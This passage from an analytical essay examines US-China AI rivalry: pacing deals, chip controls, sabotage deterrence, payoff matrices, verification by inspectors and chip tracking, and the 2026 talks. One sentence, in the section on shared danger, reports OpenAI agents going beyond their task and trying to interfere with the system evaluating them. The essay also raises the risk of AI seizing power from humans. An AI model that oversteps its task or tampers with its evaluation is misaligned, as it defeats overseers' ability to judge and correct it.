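Nobody can measure the lead exactly, either. McGuire puts China eight months behind. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese company Z.ai, predicted in June that China would match Anthropic's Mythos model before the end of 2026. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview in April, so his prediction also implies a gap of about eight months. But if the true gap in the example were 10 months, the laggard would have no time.

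### Widening the lead before a deal

McGuire wants the United States to extend its AI lead before negotiating. He thinks China will not accept serious limits, or keep to them, while it believes it can catch up. At the only official talks on AI safety under President Biden, in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. McGuire expects China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power this year as American firms, so he thinks much tighter chip controls could extend the lead to 18 or 24 months. He argues that China would then welcome even modest limits on American AI, and would keep its own promises for fear that the United States would use its superior models to catch it cheating.

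This explains why China might want a deal, but McGuire says little about why China would expect the United States to keep one. Suppose a lead of 30 months would be decisive. With an 8-month gap, China would have 22 months to detect American cheating, and with a 24-month gap it would have 6. If 10 months were decisive, an 18-month lead would already be enough, and China would depend on American self-restraint whether or not it signed a deal. McGuire's strategy works best when China expects to lose but has not yet lost. A government in that position might also turn to sabotage or war.

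The strategy also requires strict enforcement of the chip controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, says a middle path between enforcing the controls and bargaining over them is more likely.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also favours tighter controls. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies have time to set rules for AI. In the other, China is only a few months behind, so companies in both countries feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic expects safety talks with China to go best when the American lead is large. It also has a commercial interest in the controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors.

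However, Anthropic denies that there is a point at which one side wins the competition for good. If Anthropic is right, a state that is cheated can still recover, so a pacing agreement would be less dangerous for China than in the example. The argument for a large lead would then depend on what each government does with its AI in the meantime.

A leader could also use up part of its lead to make its AI safer. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 claim that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". They object that he assumed China would not attack first and that the American government would care enough about safety to slow down. *America First*, an essay on Substack, asks whether the United States could pace AI alone, since no other country can produce a frontier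 model. With an 8-month lead, the United States could stop for 8 months before China caught up, or for longer if Chinese companies depend on copying American models.

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. A simple pause would do this by freezing the gap. In an earlier essay for Lawfare, they warned that coming second "could mean annihilation" in a war against an opponent with unassailable military dominance. They want the United States to be ready to throttle China's progress, and to give up that threat in exchange for a deal that restrains both countries. McGuire would apply similar pressure to keep China well behind.

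The two governments could agree on a ceiling instead of a pause, so that the leader stops and the laggard catches up. If the gap shrank to 4 months, the laggard would have 6 months to detect cheating. The leader would lose half its lead, which McGuire and Anthropic regard as protection against China.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to restrain rivals without a treaty. They called it mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction by nuclear weapons. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, a state that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to wreck the project through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bombing the data centres. Unlike ordinary retaliation, this would stop a cheater from getting superintelligence.

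Sabotage depends on fast detection as much as a treaty does. In the example, the laggard would have 2 months to find the secret project and disable it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers build superintelligence without huge data centres, so the threat of sabotage could delay it but probably not prevent it for good. AI may also help developers become much better at keeping hackers out. A rival might then have to rely on missiles, and could fire them at a data centre it wrongly suspected.

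Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They think either might take the risk if the other's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. But by then a rival would have very little time to act, and a government that doubts its rival would attack may go ahead.

### Whether a lead would be decisive

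A lead of some months may not bring dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a very advanced system might be able to defeat today's AI but not a system one step behind it. The leader might need to be fifteen steps ahead. Rivals can also catch up by stealing a model. Most observers put AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where the top level would stop the best-equipped states. An intelligence explosion could produce a very large gap, but it would also make the leading state more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no government would hold the advantage.

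Nuclear weapons are another obstacle. To stop a rival from striking back, AI would have to find every submarine and mobile launcher, or shoot down practically every missile. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon argued in 2025 that states could counter these methods in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

Rendall and colleagues reply that humans who speculate about whether AI could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against certainty, but it isn't evidence that AI could do so. Fearon's argument seems stronger for the next few years, because someone would have to build and install the sensors and interceptors, however clever the design. Still, a government may fear a disarming strike even if it thinks one unlikely. Rendall and colleagues note that even an unjustified fear could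 make states quick to shoot in a crisis.

### How a shared danger changes the game

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mainly argue that a race is dangerous even for the winner. They list five kinds of catastrophe, including preventive war, misuse by whoever controls AGI, and AI that pursues its own goals and takes power from humans. Technical research on making AI do what its developers intend would by itself prevent only the last of these three. Faster development also leaves less time for that research, since doubling the pace halves the time researchers have to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it.

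They argue using four payoff matrices, which the table combines. Each number is the value of an outcome to one state, and higher numbers are better.

| Assumptions | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A race is more dangerous than that | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
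| Winning may not be decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | On the border |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Assurance game |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in the third row. But in that row, a state does just as well by racing as by holding back if the other holds back, and better by racing if the other races. A state with the slightest doubt that the other will hold back would therefore still race. Their conclusion depends on the last row, where they count the benefits of cooperation, such as joint safety research and a lower risk of war.

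In that row, a state should hold back if it sees at least a one in three chance that the other will too. They rightly warn against reading much into the exact numbers, since they keep the value of holding back alone at 0 throughout. If a state instead puts that value at −10, because it thinks its rival could then dominate it, it needs to be about 85% confident that the rival will also hold back. Belief in a decisive advantage can therefore prevent cooperation even in an assurance game.

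The danger of losing control can create an assurance game without any added benefits of cooperation. Take the first row, and suppose that any race, by one state or both, has a probability q of ending in a loss of control worth −6 to each. Racing alone is then worth

4(1 − q) − 6q = 4 − 10q.

When q is above 10%, a state that races alone gets less than the 3 it would get if neither raced, so each prefers to hold back if the other does. If the other is already racing, the danger exists anyway, and a state still does better by joining in. When q is 20%, a state should hold back if it is at least 62% confident that the other will, and when q is 50%, it needs to be only 20% confident.

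Both governments have to believe in the danger, though. A government that puts q at 5% still values racing alone at 3.5, so it would cheat if its partner held back. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, cites a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a reason for concern. OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. Chinese officials might take this as a warning about all advanced AI or as evidence that one American company was careless.

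Some cooperation needs no verification. Rendall and colleagues observe that no state gains if its rival loses control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods for controlling AI, as the United States shared nuclear locks with Moscow. The comparison is imperfect because an AI system that reliably follows orders is more useful to an army, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more destructive.

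### Detecting a breach in time

Even states that prefer mutual restraint need to know that others are holding back. Wagman considers perfect verification impossible and wants to make cheating detectable and leave the cheater worse off. Governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid rise in the amount of research on AI that AI does by itself. When the signs appeared, developers would slow or pause specified work before a dangerous capability arrived.

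Inspectors could look for those signs inside the companies. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work in each other's leading AI laboratories. They could question staff, examine equipment and read messages, code and records of computer use, but not change anything. The method needs no new technology because companies already log most of this. An unapproved training run would be hard to hide in an inspected laboratory.

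Secret laboratories are harder to monitor. To find them, inspectors would compare chip makers' production and sales records with the chips in declared data centres, and check satellite images and electricity use. A chip could also report its own location, although someone who extracted its secret key could fake the report.

Inspectors with this much access would learn much more than whether anyone was cheating, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. AI Frontiers replies that states can already steal most of these secrets. If that is true, inspections would reveal little that rivals couldn't already steal, but the leader's advantage is also much less secure than McGuire hopes. A government that believes it can protect its lead will be very reluctant to let a rival's inspectors read its companies' code.

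The AI Futures Project, a research group, recommends a deal under which the leading AI companies would lose their lead. In its scenario *AI 2040*, which is not a prediction, the United States and China make this deal in 2029. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up. The two countries also accept "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each puts its newest computers where the other could reach them. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than the group says it would have without the deal.

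This would meet Goldstein and Salib's condition, because China would not stay in second place. It would also bring the two sides close to the first row of the lead table, where each has the most time to detect a breach. But the United States would have to give up its most valuable secrets.

The plan depends on finding almost all the chips. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a news summary, reports that it involves tracking 98.5% of them and that the verification technology would take one to two years to develop. The remaining 1.5% could still matter. If the world had 100 million advanced chips, 1.5 million would be untracked.

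*Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* relays an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson. The deal would restrain research but let countries keep accumulating computers, which they could quickly use to build more capable AI if the deal broke down. Davidson calls this "dry tinder". In the example, a month of cheating would then bring far more than a month of progress, so the laggard would need to detect a breach much sooner. Limiting the computers themselves would reduce this danger and be easier to enforce. The post also says that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain about them.

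Much of the verification technology is also unproven. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) found no single foolproof method and recommended combining several, so that one covers the gaps in another. Nobody had established how well some of the methods that rely on special hardware work in practice. Two years later, AI Frontiers concedes that tools for checking a computer's work without exposing secrets are not yet robust against a determined state. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends building test sites and a fully verifiable data centre. Engineers could try to cheat there and measure how long inspectors took to notice. Without such trials, a lagging state cannot know whether it would be warned in 2 months or in 3.

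### Disagreements about facts and about values

The size of a decisive lead, the chance of losing control, the time it takes to detect cheating and whether China is racing are all factual questions, though nobody can measure the first three well yet. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they note that Washington has itself loosened its chip controls. The analyst Kyle Chan says in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* that the idea of a race oversimplifies the relationship. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) argues that people who think pacing would let China win misread its capabilities. The title refers to the mistaken American belief around 1960 that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles.

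Anthropic points to the tens of billions of dollars that China has put into AI and chips. The spending shows that China wants to catch up, but it may want to do so for commercial reasons or for its own safety. If China did not expect a decisive advantage from AI, it would have less reason to cheat on a pause in AI development.

The two governments could also agree on every probability and still disagree about whether domination by a rival is as bad as losing control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. In the calculation above, a state that saw a 20% risk had to be 62% confident that its rival would hold back. If it considers domination by the rival as bad as losing control, it must be 86% confident.

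Facts and values are harder to separate when people argue about who should lead. Anthropic holds that democratically elected governments should be responsible for the most powerful AI. Rendall and colleagues answer that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator at home, and the AI Futures Project fears that a tiny group would end up in control whichever country won. The argument involves both a factual question, how well elections and courts would restrain a government with superintelligence, and a question of values, whether other countries should have to live under American dominance even if those restraints held.

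## Which parts of AI policy behave like security issues

Most of what the United States and China discuss about AI would require far less of them than a pacing agreement. Fear of a decisive strategic advantage has little bearing on smaller matters, such as warning each other when a model does something dangerous. The table below sorts these matters by the three questions that helped explain why some arms agreements are easier than others.

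### Six possible agreements

| Agreement on | Could a rival turn its gain into military power? | Loss if the rival cheats | How soon cheating would show | Most like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Barely | Small | Late or never | Environment |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Barely | Small | Probably never | Environment |
| Misuse by terrorists and criminals | Barely | Mainly lost sales | Within days for public models | Environment |
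| Shared safety research | Partly | Moderate | Quickly, except for what the rival holds back | In between |
| Limits on training | Yes | Possibly independence | After months, without inspectors | Security |
| Military integration | Yes, directly | Large | Perhaps only in battle | Security |

These entries are judgments, and some are debatable. The loss column leaves out any harm a state would have suffered without an agreement.

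Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company's computers without being told to. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that rivals who already distrust each other could easily mistake such an incident for deliberate escalation. A quick message from Washington might prevent that. If the two countries agreed to report such incidents and China kept quiet about its own, the United States would have revealed some of its models' weaknesses and received nothing in return, but it would get no fewer warnings than it would without an agreement. A government could also falsely report a deliberate attack as an accident, though this would do little harm to a sceptical rival.

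Nuclear command is a military subject, but an agreement to keep humans in charge of launch decisions belongs with the easier ones. A computer could order a launch faster than a president, but speed adds little for a state whose missiles would survive a first strike, and the computer might make a mistake. Outsiders could not see whether a person still made the decision, but that hardly matters because, as with the 1963 hotline, neither side has much to gain by cheating. Agreement would be harder if AI made a disarming strike plausible, since a state that expected to lose its missiles within minutes might want a machine to fire them.

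Both governments would be safer if AI companies stopped their models from helping terrorists make a pathogen. A state that didn't require this would endanger its own citizens too, though requiring it would mean losing some sales. Each government could buy access to the other country's public models and quickly find out whether they answered dangerous questions. The burden may be unequal, however, because many Chinese companies publish models for anyone to download and cannot control what people do with them afterwards. A strict rule would be harder on them than on American companies that keep models on their own servers. The ozone negotiators settled disputes over unequal burdens with special clauses.

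Sharing safety research is riskier, because research that makes AI more obedient also makes it more useful to an army. A test of whether a model can attack a power grid can also help its developers train it to do so. A state that sent its best methods and got nothing back would lose some of its lead. But it would know at once what it had received, so the two sides could trade small pieces of research, and either could stop if the other did.

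A limit on training does badly on all three questions unless inspectors are in place. In the earlier example of a pause, a state eight months behind had only two months to discover cheating that could end its independence.

Cooperation is at least as hard on military integration, meaning building AI into weapons, intelligence and planning, because the gain is itself military power. The American military used AI extensively in the war on Iran, according to the South China Morning Post. An army that gave up such tools could lose to one that secretly kept them.

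### What the two governments agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House, as quoted in *Biden and Xi agree humans, not AI, should decide*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published before the 2026 talks, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

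The Lima statement probably changed little. A month earlier, the Biden administration had forbidden the use of AI to get around launch procedures, according to GZERO Media, which also reports that China had resisted making a public declaration. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that neither country had been about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI, and called human control "a good place to start" (The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024)). The statement was shallow cooperation by the measure of Downs and colleagues. It supports the table's classification of the subject as easy, but it does not show that the two rivals would give up anything they wanted.

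Official talks on AI then stopped for more than two years. Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) calls this gap remarkable given how fast the technology was moving. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks, and in September US and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

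Later that month Xi made a state visit to Washington, and both governments published the results. The White House text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" (Trump's preferred name for AI) and a communication channel for incidents. China's text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), is nearly identical but uses "AI" throughout. In both, the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits. Neither passage defines an incident or limits what either country may build.

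Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel. Nearly two months later, the governments still had not publicly explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

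Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings with a narrow scope, drawing on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea. Those talks are a mixed precedent, because China cancelled them in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. An AI dialogue that either side can cancel in anger may be unavailable when an incident is most likely to look like an attack.

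The next exchange in the dialogue was due "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one. It was still due on 17 November, according to EconoTimes. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen two days later. Neither China's account of their meeting nor Reuters' report of what US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said about it the next day mentions a session of the dialogue or a result from one.

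Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and called this one of the trip's major achievements (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). China's account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions. Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) lists the subjects of the three-way declaration with Putin, and AI is not among them.

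Bessent's account alone is weak evidence of what China accepted, though he may have described a private understanding accurately. The White House had also said in September that both sides agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but China went on calling it AI.

Even by Bessent's description, the promise restricts little. It allows software to choose targets as long as an officer approves the list, because the officer is then involved in the decision. Bessent added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", which leaves room for autonomy in smaller ones. Both armies could keep the promise and still build AI into almost everything they do, so the understanding does not contradict the table's last row.

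### What they left out

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. In Shenzhen Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries' data centres.

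This mostly matches the table. The two governments made promises about nuclear command and incidents, expected a limited exchange on testing, and set no limits on training or military integration. Misuse fits less well. According to Quartz (2026), Bessent said in May that the talks aimed to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state groups, but neither government mentioned these groups in its September passage on AI. The unequal burden on companies that publish their models might explain the omission, or the officials may not have got that far.

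American leaders often talk about AI in terms of who is ahead. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). He was also reluctant to add guardrails that month because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In early November, Reuters reported that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. After meeting Xi, he said they had agreed that guardrails were good (Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)).

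In Grieco's formula, Trump's remark about winning implies a very high k, as if only the gap between the two countries counted. His November condition is milder, because it would let him accept some lost progress as long as China did not pull far ahead. Bessent's reasoning is closer to Powell's, because he wanted the lead for what it could prevent. He told CNBC that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

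Xi has said that China and the United States compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate, according to Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). That is easier for the country that is behind to say, since rules that slow the most advanced models would probably restrain the leader more. Washington talks about winning, but it eased some chip controls in 2026, as DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* points out. A government that cared only about its lead over China would have had little reason to do that.

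### Other explanations for the pattern

A few outcomes in two years are a weak test, especially as most of that time passed without official talks. Negotiators needed eight years to produce even a partial ban on nuclear tests, so the lack of a limit on training by December 2026 would be unsurprising even if both governments badly wanted one. The table also comes after the agreements it seems to predict, so Fearon could fairly object that its entries fit a known result.

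Future talks will test the table's predictions better. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If the table is right, they should find it easier to define a serious incident, or to agree on rules against misuse, than to limit training. An agreement to limit training that didn't require inspectors would be strong evidence against the table.

Company interests could produce much the same pattern, because reporting an incident is a small burden for an AI company, whereas a limit on training would hold back its main product. Military use of AI helps to separate the two explanations. The largest AI companies earn most of their money from civilian customers and would lose relatively little if armies used less AI, but governments have still avoided firm limits on military use. This suggests that military motives matter too.

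Companies don't always oppose slowing down, either. ABC News reports that in September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI announced they were holding back some development, although Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. These announcements are only weak evidence that the companies would accept a treaty, because a company can reverse a voluntary slowdown whenever it likes.

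Domestic politics explains the timing better than the table does. The channel that officials opened in Geneva did not continue under the next American administration, according to Asia Society. Trump went to Shenzhen shortly after his party lost control of Congress, and analysts told Reuters that he wanted to bolster his standing. A leader in that position has reason to want a promise that makes news and requires no sacrifice, much as the Clinton administration may have wanted Kyoto for appearances.

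China may also have had reasons for talking that had little to do with AI. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, it seemed to treat the 2024 talks as part of a wider effort to steady relations, somewhat like earlier climate talks. The Americans saw them more as a national security matter. Such motives can explain why the two governments wanted some agreement, but the three questions can still help explain which subjects were safe enough to choose.

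### Whether talk of a race creates one

Governments may race partly because they keep hearing that they are in a race. In the assurance game that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one in three chance that the other will too. Suppose each government puts that chance at 50%, so both hold back. Speeches about winning then lower both estimates to 25%. Both governments now race, even though their payoffs haven't changed, and each can point to the other's racing as proof that the speeches were right.

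Speeches can also raise k, and so change the payoffs, if officials come to value being ahead for its own sake. Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that both have also said AI is valuable for global competition, which makes it very hard to take aggressive action together. AI executives likewise cite Chinese competition as a reason to keep developing AI despite the dangers they warn about.

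But if each side would do best by racing while the other holds back, calmer language would not make it safe to hold back. "Race" would then be an accurate description, and only different payoffs or better monitoring would help. Leaders who publicly endorse guardrails might also, if they are believed, make each side think the other is more likely to hold back.

The effect of leaders' words on policy is hard to measure. In November Trump spoke more warmly about guardrails than he had in September, yet his administration tightened chip restrictions that same month, so American policy does not simply follow the president's language. Speeches probably matter most when governments have little other evidence of what their rivals are doing. If inspectors could show each side what the other was training, neither would have to guess from what the other's leaders said about winning.
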